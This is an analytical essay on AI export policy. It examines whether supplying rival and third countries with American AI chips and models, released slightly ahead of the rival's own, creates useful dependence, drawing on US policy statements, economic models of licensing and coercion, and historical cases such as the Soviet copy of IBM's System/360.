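# Making Other Countries Dependent on Your AI Models: Does the Strategy Work?

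## The strategy and its proponents

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of data to write, translate, produce code and carry out tasks. American companies make the strongest models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. Under the dependence strategy, a state or its companies supply a foreign country with technology so that the country relies on it and develops less of its own. When the customer is a rival, advocates add a timing rule called "release just ahead", under which the seller offers something only slightly better than the rival can make at that moment. The denial strategy withholds the technology to slow the rival down. Washington has tried both strategies on China since 2022, mostly with AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run models. Whether the dependence strategy would work with the models themselves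 is a newer question.

### What the supplier can take back

An AI service rests on several layers, which the industry calls the technology stack: chips, the software that programs them, cloud data centres, models, and the applications people use. A country can become dependent on a supplier at any layer, but how much power the supplier gains varies greatly between layers.

Chips create dependence mostly through software. Nvidia, the American company that dominates AI chip design, has spent nearly two decades refining CUDA, a programming platform for its own chips. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described the result as path dependence, because engineers who build on CUDA's libraries of ready-made code develop skills and programs that tie their next purchase to Nvidia. But sold chips are "gone forever", according to CNAS's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), and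 the seller can bargain again only when the buyer replaces them, every three to four years. An American cloud company that rents out the same computing power can shut off access at any time and negotiate again at every renewal.

A hosted model is like the rented chip. It runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and customers reach it over the internet. They write software around its particular behaviour but have no copy of it, so the company or its government can end their access overnight. Jamison (2026) notes in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that the US government restricted access to some of the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American developer, and then lifted the restrictions.

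An open-weight model gives the supplier almost no control, because the developer publishes the trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, run and adapt. Users then depend on the model through habit and the adaptations they have accumulated. Alibaba, a Chinese technology company, publishes an open-weight family named Qwen, and its developers counted more than 180,000 derivative versions, according to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026). Alibaba cannot recall any of them and can only withhold the next release. A hosted model gives the supplier the most control, so it is also the form that a suspicious government has the most reason to refuse.

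### From release to leverage

Suppose a supplier is well ahead of a rival. It keeps its best product at home and sells the rival one slightly better than the rival's own companies can make. Banks, factories and ministries buy the import because it is better today. Domestic developers lose customers, investors and officials see less reason to fund them, and their next product arrives later or turns out weaker. The supplier then sells a slightly better version, and the cycle repeats. After some years much of the rival's economy runs on the import, and the supplier can demand concessions by threatening a cutoff (the withdrawal of a technology from foreign users who already rely on it).

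Buyers will stay with their domestic suppliers if the exported product is too small an improvement, but too large an improvement gives the rival abilities it would otherwise lack. The rival can use better chips to train its own models, and its developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice known as distillation.

Even a well-judged notch may encourage the Chinese investment it is meant to discourage. *Back to the Future*, published in July 2025 by the New York research firm Rhodium Group, attributes this to a "sliding scale", under which Washington permits better exports as Chinese products improve. Progress at home then earns China better imports, which gives Beijing a reason to keep funding its own chipmakers.

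For the strategy to work with models, five claims have to hold:

1. Uptake: the rival's firms and agencies adopt the supplied model.
2. Lock-in: once they have adopted it, replacing it is costly.
3. Deterrence: because the model is available, the rival invests less in its own.
4. Leverage: the supplier can use the dependence to win concessions.
5. Transfer of safety: the supplier's safeguards (the trained refusals, filters and monitoring that limit harmful uses) and its safety rules travel with the model.

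A country can adopt a foreign model widely and still fund its own, in which case the supplier gains little beyond revenue. Using leverage also undermines deterrence, since a supplier that carries out its threat gives every customer a reason to build a substitute. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* in August 2025, Chris Miller, the historian of the chip industry, asked how addicted China would let itself become and whether Washington could use the addiction later.

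Proponents discuss the transfer of safety least. The newsletter Big Technology came close to making this case when it argued that exporting Nvidia's technology worldwide makes models abroad more likely to carry American values. The argument is weak for chips, because a chip runs whatever model its owner loads. In an April 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, how building on American technology would stop a capable Chinese model from launching cyberattacks. "There's no guarantee either way," Huang replied. The argument is stronger for hosted models, because the supplier runs the filters.

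### Lutnick, Sacks and Huang on chips

The best-known statement of the strategy is about Nvidia's H20 chip. Nvidia designed the chip for China in late 2023 to stay within American export controls, the laws that require companies to get a government licence before supplying certain technologies to foreigners. The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by requiring a licence for them, then promised in July to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the reversal on CNBC on 15 July, saying the aim was to sell China enough chips "that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack" (Fortune, 2025).

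Lutnick also gave the timing rule, which was to sell China something a little better than its own companies could make, "so they keep buying our chips", according to *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025), a short Bloomberg dispatch on the interview. He said China would not get the three best American chips, and that "fourth best is where we've come out". In CNBC's own report, which Newsio reposted, Lutnick granted that the Chinese were "more than capable of building their own". On that account, the strategy depends entirely on persuading China not to use an ability it already has.

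David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, defended the reversal the same day. He did not want to "hand Huawei the entire Chinese market", as quoted by the trade site Wccftech, when Nvidia could compete for a large part of it with a weaker chip. Huawei is the Chinese company that makes the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's chips. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reported the hope that renewed sales would blunt Huawei's efforts to win more of the world market.

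Huang made the same case at greater length to an audience in Washington in December 2025, in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). "We can't concede the market to them," he said, arguing that if American firms stay out, Chinese engineers will build a complete stack of their own and then export it. In the interview with Patel, he added the lock-in argument. By his count, half of the world's AI developers are in China, and he argued that computing platforms such as x86 and Arm, the two main families of processor design, have lasted because switching away from them takes so much time and effort.

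Patel objected that Tesla sold excellent cars in China for years, and Apple excellent phones, yet neither locked the country in, and Chinese makers of both products now thrive. American AI companies already run their models on several makers' chips. Huang answered that a driver can change car brands in a day, but a developer cannot change computing platforms that easily. Patel then pointed to an apparent contradiction. Huang held both that Nvidia would beat Huawei because its chips are better and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang saw no conflict, since buyers without a better choice take the one they have. His reply is coherent, but it means that American chips do add something to Chinese AI, which was Patel's original worry.

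These speakers had other reasons to want the sales. Nvidia said that the April restriction cost it $8 billion in H20 sales in a single quarter. Officials also gave more than one explanation for the reversal. Rhodium Group recorded that Lutnick also suggested it was a concession in return for Chinese rare-earth magnets, though Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that no such trade would happen. The "addiction" remark is good evidence that the idea circulated at the top of the administration, but weaker evidence of a worked-out plan. By December 2025, Sacks was complaining that China had understood the strategy and was rejecting the chips, as Bloomberg Government reported in *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

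### The rolling threshold

The most precise proposal for selling China chips only slightly better than its own came from Congress. On 25 August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to Lutnick to propose a "rolling technical threshold". Moolenaar objected to measuring exports against American products, as the "fourth best" formula does. He wanted the government to permit only chips that improve marginally on the most advanced chip China can make at a commercially relevant scale. Commerce would set the threshold for each chip generation using four measures it already uses: total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. It would decide when to move the threshold based on an annual intelligence assessment of Chinese production.

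The choice of yardstick has large effects, because an outdated American chip can still comfortably outperform China's best. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment cite Nvidia's H200, which has been superseded by a newer generation but still has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C. They would also peg exports to Chinese performance, but at parity rather than slightly above it.

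Moolenaar paired the threshold with a cap that would hold China's total computing power, from both domestic and imported chips, to 10% of America's. The cap is in tension with the goal of dependence, because every additional chip Huawei makes reduces permitted American imports by one. Moolenaar put American deployment in 2025 at about 14 million AI chips and Huawei's output at no more than 200,000. On a crude one-year count that treats all chips as equal, that leaves room for 1.2 million imports. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite an outside estimate of about 800,000 for Huawei, which would cut the allowance to 600,000. Any Chinese demand above the cap would go to the domestic industry that the sales were supposed to deprive of customers. Moolenaar deliberately accepted this tension, as the letter's stated aim was both to keep China dependent and to limit its AI.

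One reason Moolenaar gave for the limit, which proponents of chip sales tend to omit, is that chips even moderately better than China's own would strengthen Chinese competitors of American cloud companies and model developers. A country's dependence on American chips can therefore help it compete with American companies in cloud services and AI models.

### Models in place of chips

No American official appears to have proposed the same strategy for models, with China as the customer. The closest official text is a passage on cloud computing in Moolenaar's letter, which recommends letting Chinese customers rent American chips remotely, up to the same threshold, because this would still have the benefit of "locking Chinese customers into the U.S. technology stack". Cloud providers would check who their customers are, log each job, and refuse military users and anyone trying to train a frontier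 model. Most of the argument for renting out chips would also apply to hosted models, but Moolenaar did not extend it to them.

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute in July 2026, Jamison urged Washington to spread American AI so widely that the world "cannot live without it", and wrote approvingly of "addicting global consumers". Jamison's argument relies on a network effect, in which more users bring more data and feedback that improve the model, while software and expertise accumulate around it. On this view, restricting access sends customers to competitors, and the alternatives that emerge tend to last. The argument implies that people with access to a good foreign model have less need to build their own, which is the deterrence claim applied to models. Jamison accepted that denial could still make sense for capabilities with clear military uses and for adversarial governments,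 but those exceptions exclude much of what a strategy aimed at Beijing would need to reach.

An article in Just Security, a journal of national security law and policy, argued for a similar aim without the language of addiction. It argued that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI and that the United States should try to remain the central platform on which others build.

The timing rule is also harder to apply to models than to chips. China lags in chips because it cannot manufacture enough good ones, which is slow to fix, but its lag in models is short. In June 2026 Gordon (2026) reported one Chinese developer's estimate that it was three to six months behind the frontier. An American model released just ahead of such a competitor would keep its edge for less time than many organisations need to approve new software. It would also have to compete on price. Gordon compared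 the $50 that Anthropic charged per million output tokens (word fragments) for its Fable 5 model with the $3.48 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek charged for V4 Pro. V4 Pro is somewhat worse, but it costs about a fourteenth as much and its users can keep it.

### The version for third countries

The United States has officially adopted a separate version of the strategy, aimed at countries that are not rivals. On 23 July 2025, eight days after Lutnick's remark, President Trump signed an order to promote exports of the whole American AI stack. Its stated purpose, as given in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), is to ensure that American "AI technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", both to strengthen relationships with allies and to secure continued American dominance. The policy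 clause of the White House order also aims to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The order created the American AI Exports Program, under the Commerce Department, which supports "full-stack" packages. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted by DW, also includes the aim of stopping rivals from making American allies dependent on their technology. In September 2026, Lutnick still described the effort to make the American stack "successful around the world" as a large part of the job, according to Axios' *Lutnick's G20 summit flex* (2026).

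The strategy has a different logic for third countries than for China. Most third countries would not build a frontier model anyway, so there is little domestic investment to deter. Washington instead wants to keep them from choosing a Chinese supplier. Uptake therefore matters most, along with the price and conditions of the offer, and the government need not hold back its best product to keep the customer behind. Washington can also pursue this version while denying technology to China. Fedasiuk (2026) summed up this combination in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, writing that America should export its advanced computing power, "just not to China".

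### Denial, and the strategy in reverse

Until 2022 American governments generally sought to stay a generation or two ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration abandoned that approach. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, announced that the United States would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, as Phillips-Robins and Tan recount, and Washington set a performance limit for exported chips and then lowered it. In a Hudson Institute essay, David Feith makes the case for denying China chips. He argues that computing power is China's main constraint and that the American advantage will last only as long as policy protects it. Critics reply that scarcity drives China to build its own chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argued that cutting China off from American chips would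 make its chip industry more effective.

The disagreement is about how far Chinese production responds to American policy. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds projected the ratio of American to Chinese computing power in 2030. If Washington channels Chinese demand through American cloud companies, the ratio is 5 to 1 when China fails to scale up its chip industry and 3 to 1 when it succeeds. If Washington enforces strict controls, the ratios are 17 to 1 and 5 to 1. If the proponents of dependence are entirely right that selling keeps Chinese production weak and denial makes it strong, both policies lead to a ratio of 5 to 1. Even under the assumption most favorable to it, then, the dependence strategy gives the United States no more of a lead in computing power than strict controls would, and its advocates must find the gain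 in revenue or leverage.

China gives away many of its models as open weights, and some Americans see this as China's version of the same strategy. Huang has compared Chinese AI exports with Huawei's 5G telephone networks, arguing that the supplier that arrives first becomes "sticky" and others build on top of it. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) pointed out that the chips and cloud services the United States exports can also help Chinese models spread. Another Just Security article described wide use of Chinese models by American companies, 179 of which urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment doubts the strategic reading. Singer told DW that China is "certainly not" pursuing AI dominance and is filling gaps that the United States has left.

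Whatever Beijing intends, open weights suit the first steps of the strategy better than the last. They attract users at low cost, but the supplier cannot threaten to cut customers off from files they already have. That could change if Chinese developers keep their strongest models on their own servers. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, expects that the most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable, and Jamison cites reports that Beijing is considering tighter export controls on them. Foreign firms that had built on the free versions would then have to choose between an ageing copy and a hosted service that a Chinese company or its government could switch off.

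## Theory: when supplying a rival stops it from building its own

The deterrence claim, that a rival with access to foreign technology will invest less in its own, has a close counterpart in the economics of licensing. Companies regularly license patented technology to competitors, and since the 1980s economists have worked out when this benefits the owner and when it instead makes the competitor stronger.

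### Licensing a competitor out of research

Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, studied an incumbent that owns the technology for a market and faces a newcomer that has not yet started its own research. The newcomer might invent something better and take the market. If the incumbent offers a licence before the research begins, the newcomer can profit immediately from the existing technology and has less to gain from inventing a replacement. The incumbent gives up part of its market to avoid the risk of losing all of it. According to Hasson (2004), in *Horizontal Licensing*, a later paper by Carl Shapiro confirmed the result for a market with two established sellers.

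In a simple version of the argument, research costs K, succeeds with probability p, and is worth V if it succeeds. Without a licence, the newcomer does the research if pV is greater than K. If it already earns L from a licence, it would give up L by switching to its own invention. Success then adds only V − L, so the newcomer does the research only if p(V − L) is greater than K. Economists call this the replacement effect, after Kenneth Arrow's 1962 argument that a company gains less from an invention that replaces profits it already earns.

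A newcomer may accept a licence that is still too small to stop its research. To make research unprofitable, the licence has to earn the newcomer more than V − K/p, which is always more than pV − K, the profit it could expect from research without a licence. If the incumbent offers something in between, the newcomer buys the licence and continues its own research, so the dependence strategy achieves uptake without deterrence.

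Gallini's result also requires that a licence does not make the newcomer better at research. Choi (1995) pointed this out in *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing*, noting that innovation is usually cumulative, so a licence can help the licensee develop the next product. In Choi's model, the owner can license either its core technology or a less valuable, peripheral one. The core technology lowers the licensee's costs and also gives it a probability θ of winning the race to develop the next generation. If winning is worth V, licensing the core technology reduces the owner's expected future income from V to (1 − θ)V. The better the licensee is at absorbing new knowledge, the higher θ is.

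Choi argued that this danger alone need not prevent a deal, because the licensee could pay the owner for the expected loss. But no contract can describe know-how precisely enough for a court to check what the owner delivered. Companies have partial remedies, such as royalties on each unit sold and grant-back clauses, which oblige the licensee to share its improvements. Choi cites a survey that found grant-back clauses in 43% of licences. These remedies only work if there are courts that both sides accept, and the United States has no court that could make a Chinese developer hand over its improvements. Companies that cannot protect themselves by contract tend to license older technology. In one study Choi cites, British firms preferred to license earlier generations of technology in India, much as Lutnick proposed to sell China the fourth-best chip.

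AI models fit Choi's assumption better than Gallini's, because customers can use them for distillation.

The size of the gap between the two sides also matters. Gallini and Winter (1985), in *Licensing in the Theory of Innovation*, found that licensing between two firms discourages research when their production costs start far apart and encourages it when they start close together. A licence spares a firm that is far behind the expense of unnecessary research. When the firms are close, each has more to gain from inventing because it can license the invention to the other. The model covers production costs, not product quality, so it applies to AI only by analogy. But it suggests that supplying a rival discourages research most when the rival is far behind, and Chinese model developers are only months behind. Releasing a product just ahead of the rival's does not change that, because the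 result depends on the gap between the two sides' own technologies.

### Low prices and installed bases

An incumbent can also discourage competitors through limit pricing, which means charging less than the most profitable price so that a newcomer with higher costs or an inferior product could not recover its investment. The usual objection is that the newcomer should consider what the incumbent will charge after it enters, not the current price, and a price war would hurt the incumbent too. A low price is a stronger deterrent if it has a lasting effect.

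In software, a low price can build an installed base, the stock of existing users. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition between Linux, a free operating system that volunteers and companies develop jointly, and Microsoft's Windows. In each period, new users arrive and each of them chooses one system. Each system becomes more valuable as its installed base grows, because users report faults and other companies write programs for it. The effect of past users fades at a constant rate. Linux improves more with each additional user than Windows does.

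In this model, Windows starts ahead and stays ahead however quickly Linux learns, provided the effect of past users does not fade too fast. Microsoft keeps its lead by setting a price below the one that would maximise its immediate profit. If Microsoft considered only current profit, Linux would eventually replace Windows.

This is good support for uptake and lock-in, but it offers little support for deterrence. In the model, Linux never leaves the market and keeps improving. A low price cannot drive out a competitor that does not need to make a profit, and Chinese developers that give their models away resemble Linux in this respect.

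In the model, piracy also helps Windows. People who copy it illegally pay Microsoft nothing, but they add to the installed base, and some of them would otherwise have used Linux. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat compared server shipments in 45 countries in 2001 and found that Linux did worse relative to Windows where piracy was more common. The evidence is weak, since the p-value is about 0.09 and they controlled only for income per head. Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, made a similar point about China, where Windows sold for $2.50 in a Beijing bookstore and so cost most people about the same as Linux. By the same reasoning, an American developer that wanted to create dependence would have a reason to tolerate Chinese users who reach its models through resellers or borrowed accounts.

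Government buyers can overturn this result by committing to Linux regardless of price or quality when they would otherwise have chosen Windows. If enough customers do this, or if Linux improves fast enough through use, Microsoft eventually has to leave the market. In a sample of 22 countries, Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat found that Linux had a larger share in the ten where official bodies promoted open-source software, although governments may also promote what their engineers already use. Committing to Linux can leave a country worse off if Linux is the inferior system, but a government that wants its own technology for security reasons may accept that loss.

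Proponents of chip sales also hope to deprive Chinese companies of the experience that comes with sales. *Subsidizing the Competition* (Hollis 1996) models this effect, known as learning by doing, with new firms whose later costs are lower the more they produce early on. The less each one sells at first, the weaker a competitor it becomes, so a market leader can gain from having many small competitors instead of a few large ones. In one simulation, the leader's profit rises from 3,334 with three competitors to 6,007 with seven. Sacks's hope of blunting Huawei this way is weaker if the Chinese government reserves part of the home market for domestic suppliers, because they would still gain experience there.

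### A break-even example

These models of competing firms leave out the risk of a cutoff. The following example includes that risk, using invented numbers. A country can build its own AI model, which would be worth 100 to it and cost C, or use a foreign model worth 95 for as long as the supplier provides it. The foreign model is worth less because the country cannot adapt it freely or sell it abroad. If the supplier cuts the country off, which the country estimates will happen with probability q, it has to fall back on older tools worth 60.

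Building gives the country 100 − C. Buying gives it 95(1 − q) + 60q, which simplifies to 95 − 35q. Building therefore pays when

5 + 35q > C.

If C is 10, the country should build when q is above 1/7, or about 14%. A 3% annual risk of a cutoff adds up to roughly that much over five years.

Access to the foreign model can also reduce C, because it makes copying cheaper. If C falls to 6, the threshold drops to 1/35, or about 3%. The country then needs much less reason for distrust before it builds, even though the supplier has made no threat and changed no policy.

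Many governments also value having their own model for national security. If this adds a bonus of B, building is worthwhile when 5 + B + 35q is greater than C. With C at 10, a bonus of 3 lowers the threshold for q to about 6%, and with a bonus above 5 the country builds even if it is certain the supplier will never cut it off. If C is 6, a bonus above 1 is enough.

Such bonuses are plausible. Kooi, who studies how governments should intervene in markets for national security, reports that the value of moving production back home rose more than fivefold between 1997 and 2017. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect governments to think about AI as they do about combat aircraft. A country that buys advanced aircraft but cannot design and build them always relies on its foreign supplier. Their model is qualitative, so it cannot be used to estimate the size of the bonus. But in the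 example, a bonus of only 5% of the AI model's value is enough to remove the supplier's influence over the decision.

The supplier can raise the threshold by offering a better product. If the foreign model is worth 105, the country loses 45 in a cutoff instead of 35, but the threshold still rises to 33%. A better fallback also raises the threshold. If the country would still have tools worth 80 after a cutoff, perhaps because it has kept an open-weight model, the threshold is also 33%.

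| Case | Building pays when | Threshold for q |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case, C = 10 | 5 + 35q > 10 | 14% |
| Cheaper copying, C = 6 | 5 + 35q > 6 | 3% |
| Security bonus of 3, C = 10 | 8 + 35q > 10 | 6% |
| Foreign model worth 105, C = 10 | 45q − 5 > 10 | 33% |
| Fallback worth 80, C = 10 | 5 + 15q > 10 | 33% |

Both changes make the country less likely to build its own model. But the better model increases the supplier's leverage, raising the loss it can threaten from 35 to 45, while the better fallback reduces that loss to 15.

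### Dependence as a source of power

Most theories of economic power between states are based on the loss a supplier can threaten. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade gives a country influence when its partner would suffer from an interruption and could not easily find other buyers or sellers. His main example was Germany in the 1930s, which bought so much from the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe that they came to rely on the German market. Germany often paid well to create this dependence. Hirschman also devised a measure of trade concentration, an early form of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

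Hirschman mostly studied pairs of countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, examines global networks such as the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments. These networks concentrate traffic in a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). A hosted AI model could allow both, because every question a foreign ministry or company asks passes through the provider's servers, and the provider can stop answering.

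*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models these ideas formally, using financial services as its example. A dominant country, the hegemon, sells a financial service worldwide, and every other country also has a domestic alternative. Both kinds of service become more productive as more institutions use them, but each alternative has users in only one country.

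The model has three stages. All governments first set taxes and subsidies for their own companies. The hegemon then makes each foreign institution a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which the institution must meet the hegemon's demands or lose access to the hegemon's service. Production follows. An institution accepts if the hegemon's terms leave it at least as well off as the domestic alternative alone would. The hegemon's power is the difference between what the institution can earn with the service, before any demands, and what it can earn without it.

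In the model, the hegemon widens this gap in two ways. It encourages foreign institutions to use its service, which makes everyone more productive, and it discourages them from using domestic alternatives, which then have too few users to work well. The release-just-ahead strategy likewise aims to supply a good import and leave the domestic industry neglected. Clayton and colleagues find that the hegemon pushes the world to use its service more than would be efficient.

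Other governments anticipate this and, in the basic model, respond by subsidising the domestic alternative and blocking the hegemon's service completely. They do so because the hegemon would take all the gains from the relationship, leaving each country no better off than with its own alternative, and using the foreign service weakens that alternative. The hegemon loses all its power, and every country is worse off than if no hegemon existed. Complete separation is an extreme result of a simple model, and Clayton and colleagues expect only a tendency towards it in general. They also describe a "fragmentation doom loop", in which one country's withdrawal can lead others to withdraw.

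John Sturm Becko and Daniel O'Connor (2024) focus on the supplier, studying which policies a powerful country should adopt in peacetime to gain leverage it can use later. Together, the two approaches describe a supplier trying to make its product indispensable and a buyer trying to keep a substitute available.

Buyers may also reduce their dependence to discourage a conflict. In a model by Besancenot and Vranceanu, described in ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest*, a country that depends heavily on an aggressor cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, because retaliating would hurt the country itself too much. Cutting its dependence in advance makes the threat credible, at some cost in peacetime. When each side knows the other's position, this works only if the two economies are moderately integrated.

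Companies have less reason than governments to protect themselves from dependence. A bank that adopts a foreign AI model considers its own costs but not the leverage it gives a foreign government over the whole country. Chinese companies might therefore adopt American models readily while Beijing pays for alternatives. In a separate paper on whether to threaten companies or governments, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a hegemon builds power by demanding actions that hurt the targeted company less than they benefit the hegemon. Threatening a government gives up some of that advantage, but the government can then put pressure on companies the hegemon could not easily reach.

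### The commitment problem

A customer's dependence is useful to a supplier because the supplier can cut the customer off, and the customer avoids becoming dependent for the same reason. Economists call this a commitment problem. The supplier would gain by promising never to use this power, but the customer has little reason to believe the promise, because the supplier would benefit from breaking it once the customer had no alternative.

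In the invented example, a country that has no time to build a substitute would give up anything up to 35 to avoid a cutoff. If it has time to build one for 10, it will not keep giving up more than 5, because building would leave it with 90 and buying leaves it with 95. If copying lowers the cost of building to 6, the limit falls to 1. A supplier can therefore demand a great deal once if it takes its customer by surprise, but over the long run it can ask only for small concessions.

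Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon does better if it commits to taking only a small, fixed share of what foreign institutions earn with its service. Other governments then still tax the service but no longer block it, so the hegemon earns something instead of nothing, and the other countries are better off than under complete separation. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes the international institutions that the United States built after the Second World War as commitment devices of this kind. Clayton and colleagues suggest that Washington and Beijing have both become less committed to such rules, which may help explain why other governments are now spending more on economic security.

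Companies that sell specialised products face a similar problem. A buyer that has to invest in equipment or training for one supplier's product fears that the supplier will later raise its price. Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini showed in 1988 that a supplier can reassure such buyers by licensing its technology to a second company, as Hollis recounts. An American AI company could similarly let a Chinese company host its model on Chinese servers, or give customers a copy of the weights. Either would lower the risk of a cutoff but also take away the leverage the strategy is meant to create.

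A supplier could also try to hide its intentions so that customers underestimate the risk, but American officials have stated theirs openly. Lutnick said on television that the aim was addiction, and any Chinese official who heard the interview had reason to raise their estimate of q. If Sacks was right that China understood the strategy and rejected the chips, China did what the theory predicts.

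A supplier also loses leverage faster than it loses market share. Clayton and colleagues point out that controlling 95% of an input gives far more power than controlling 85%. Take the type of production function they use, with an elasticity of substitution (a measure of how readily buyers switch between products) of 3. Losing an input that makes up 95% of spending in its category then raises the category's cost to about 4.5 times its original level. At a share of 85%, the cost rises to about 2.6 times its original level, and at 50% it rises by about 40%. A country can therefore remove much of the threat with an alternative that serves only a small part of its market.

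Europe recently reduced its large dependence on Russian energy quickly. Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports fell from 45% in 2022 to 13% in 2025, and its share of oil imports fell from 27% to 3%, according to the IMF's *Rethinking Free Trade* (2026). The change was expensive, and it took a war in Ukraine to bring it about. Europe could also buy gas from other countries, while a country that loses access to American models has fewer suppliers of comparable quality.

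### Where AI models do not fit

The economic models treat the supplier as a single decision-maker, but American AI comes from several competing companies, each of which wants revenue whether or not Washington gains leverage. The timing rule of releasing a model just ahead of China's would fail if any one of them sold a stronger model in that market. The government could enforce the rule through export controls, but it would have to measure Chinese models and adjust the limit every few months.

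The customer in these models is also weaker than China. Clayton and colleagues allow for only one hegemon, although they estimate that China has considerable power through manufacturing and that American power relies heavily on financial services. China can respond to a threat to cut off AI models with its own threats, for instance over rare-earth magnets, so American leverage depends on what each side would lose.

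Financial networks are also harder for users to leave than AI models. A bank needs a payment system that other banks use, so a domestic alternative with few members is nearly useless. A company can use an AI model productively even if nobody else does. The network effect that Jamison describes would make the two cases more alike, but it affects how fast a model improves and does not prevent a company from using another model today.

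AI models also go out of date quickly. In the Windows model, when the effect of past adoption fades too fast, Microsoft loses the market even if it gives Windows away. An AI company's customers may keep software and habits that tie them to it from one version to the next, which would slow the fading. If they can easily switch to whichever model is best, past adoption matters little.

The example treats building and buying as alternatives, although a large country can do both. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) models a government that divides a budget between data, computing power, models and local norms, and separately decides how open to be to foreign technology. The government opens up until the benefit of opening further equals the added risk. The model assumes that openness does not affect the return on domestic spending, so a government can buy more foreign AI without building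 any less. The paper does not test this assumption, but the result matches what some governments are doing. India is funding its own language models through a programme worth about $1.14 billion while staying involved in international AI development, and the United Arab Emirates has a partnership with Microsoft while investing in a sovereign cloud.

Finally, Clayton and colleagues assume that a country cannot build a financial system in the medium run after it has been cut off, so it has to prepare in advance. Whether this holds for AI depends on what the country already has. A country without computing power or skilled developers would need years to replace a foreign model, and the threat of a cutoff would be serious throughout. Chinese developers are already close behind American ones and could offer customers a replacement within months, so a cutoff would do less damage and the threat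 of one would give Washington less bargaining power.

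## Historical cases: computers, software and nuclear fuel

Four historical cases offer some evidence of how strongly, and for how long, a foreign product discourages a domestic one: the Soviet decision in the late 1960s to copy IBM's computers, the spread of pirated Windows in China, American sales of enriched uranium to allies, and Huawei's loss of Google's Android services in 2019. In each case it matters who wanted the dependence, whether domestic work shrank, what power the supplier gained and what ended the arrangement.

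### The Soviet copy of the IBM System/360

In 1964 IBM, then the dominant American computer maker, announced the System/360, a family of machines of different sizes that all ran the same programs. Customers could move to a larger model without rewriting their software. The Soviet Union had many computers but no comparable family. Twenty-six institutes and design bureaus worked on computers and their parts, and their machines were mostly incompatible, according to *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, a memoir on computer-museum.ru by Viktor Przhiyalkovsky, who later became chief designer of the ES programme.

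In January 1967 a Soviet commission recommended adopting the architecture of IBM's 360, the instructions and data formats that programs rely on. The main attraction was the software that IBM and its customers had already written, which the commission presumed Soviet users could get. On 30 December 1967 the Council of Ministers ordered a large expansion of computer production, including a compatible family known as Ryad ("row"). The East European allies joined over the next two years. The idea may be older, since Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Soviet official had leaked the decision about ten years earlier, which would be almost as soon as IBM announced the machines.

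IBM did not plan this, and American export rules blocked most sales. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical documents, some public and some proprietary, helped the copyists more than the few machines they obtained. IBM still looked for customers in the bloc. In 1971 the head of the joint programme's coordination centre wrote to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to complain that IBM was offering Czechoslovakia refurbished 360s at a quarter of their original price. Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2026), in *Production of Computing Technology in USSR*, found the letter in declassified party archives.

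Many historians and former engineers think the decision to copy Western computers set Soviet computing back. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a master's thesis on Western export controls, argues that the decision tied Soviet progress to Western innovation. The decision came within months of Washington agreeing to license production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe, and the thesis links the two events. Its explanation closely matches the deterrence claim, since it argues that Moscow moved resources away from its own research once foreign technology looked obtainable.

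The CIA's analysts also thought the choice would hold the bloc back. By adopting IBM's architecture, the bloc had committed itself to following every later change. The analysts put the lag at about seven years in the mid-1970s and expected Soviet machines of the late 1980s to resemble Western models of the early 1970s. Copying also saved less work than its advocates had hoped. Soviet circuits ran at different speeds from IBM's, which made IBM's microcode (the lowest layer of software, which drives the circuits) practically useless. Western experts judged that duplicating IBM's operating systems took about as long as IBM had needed to write them.

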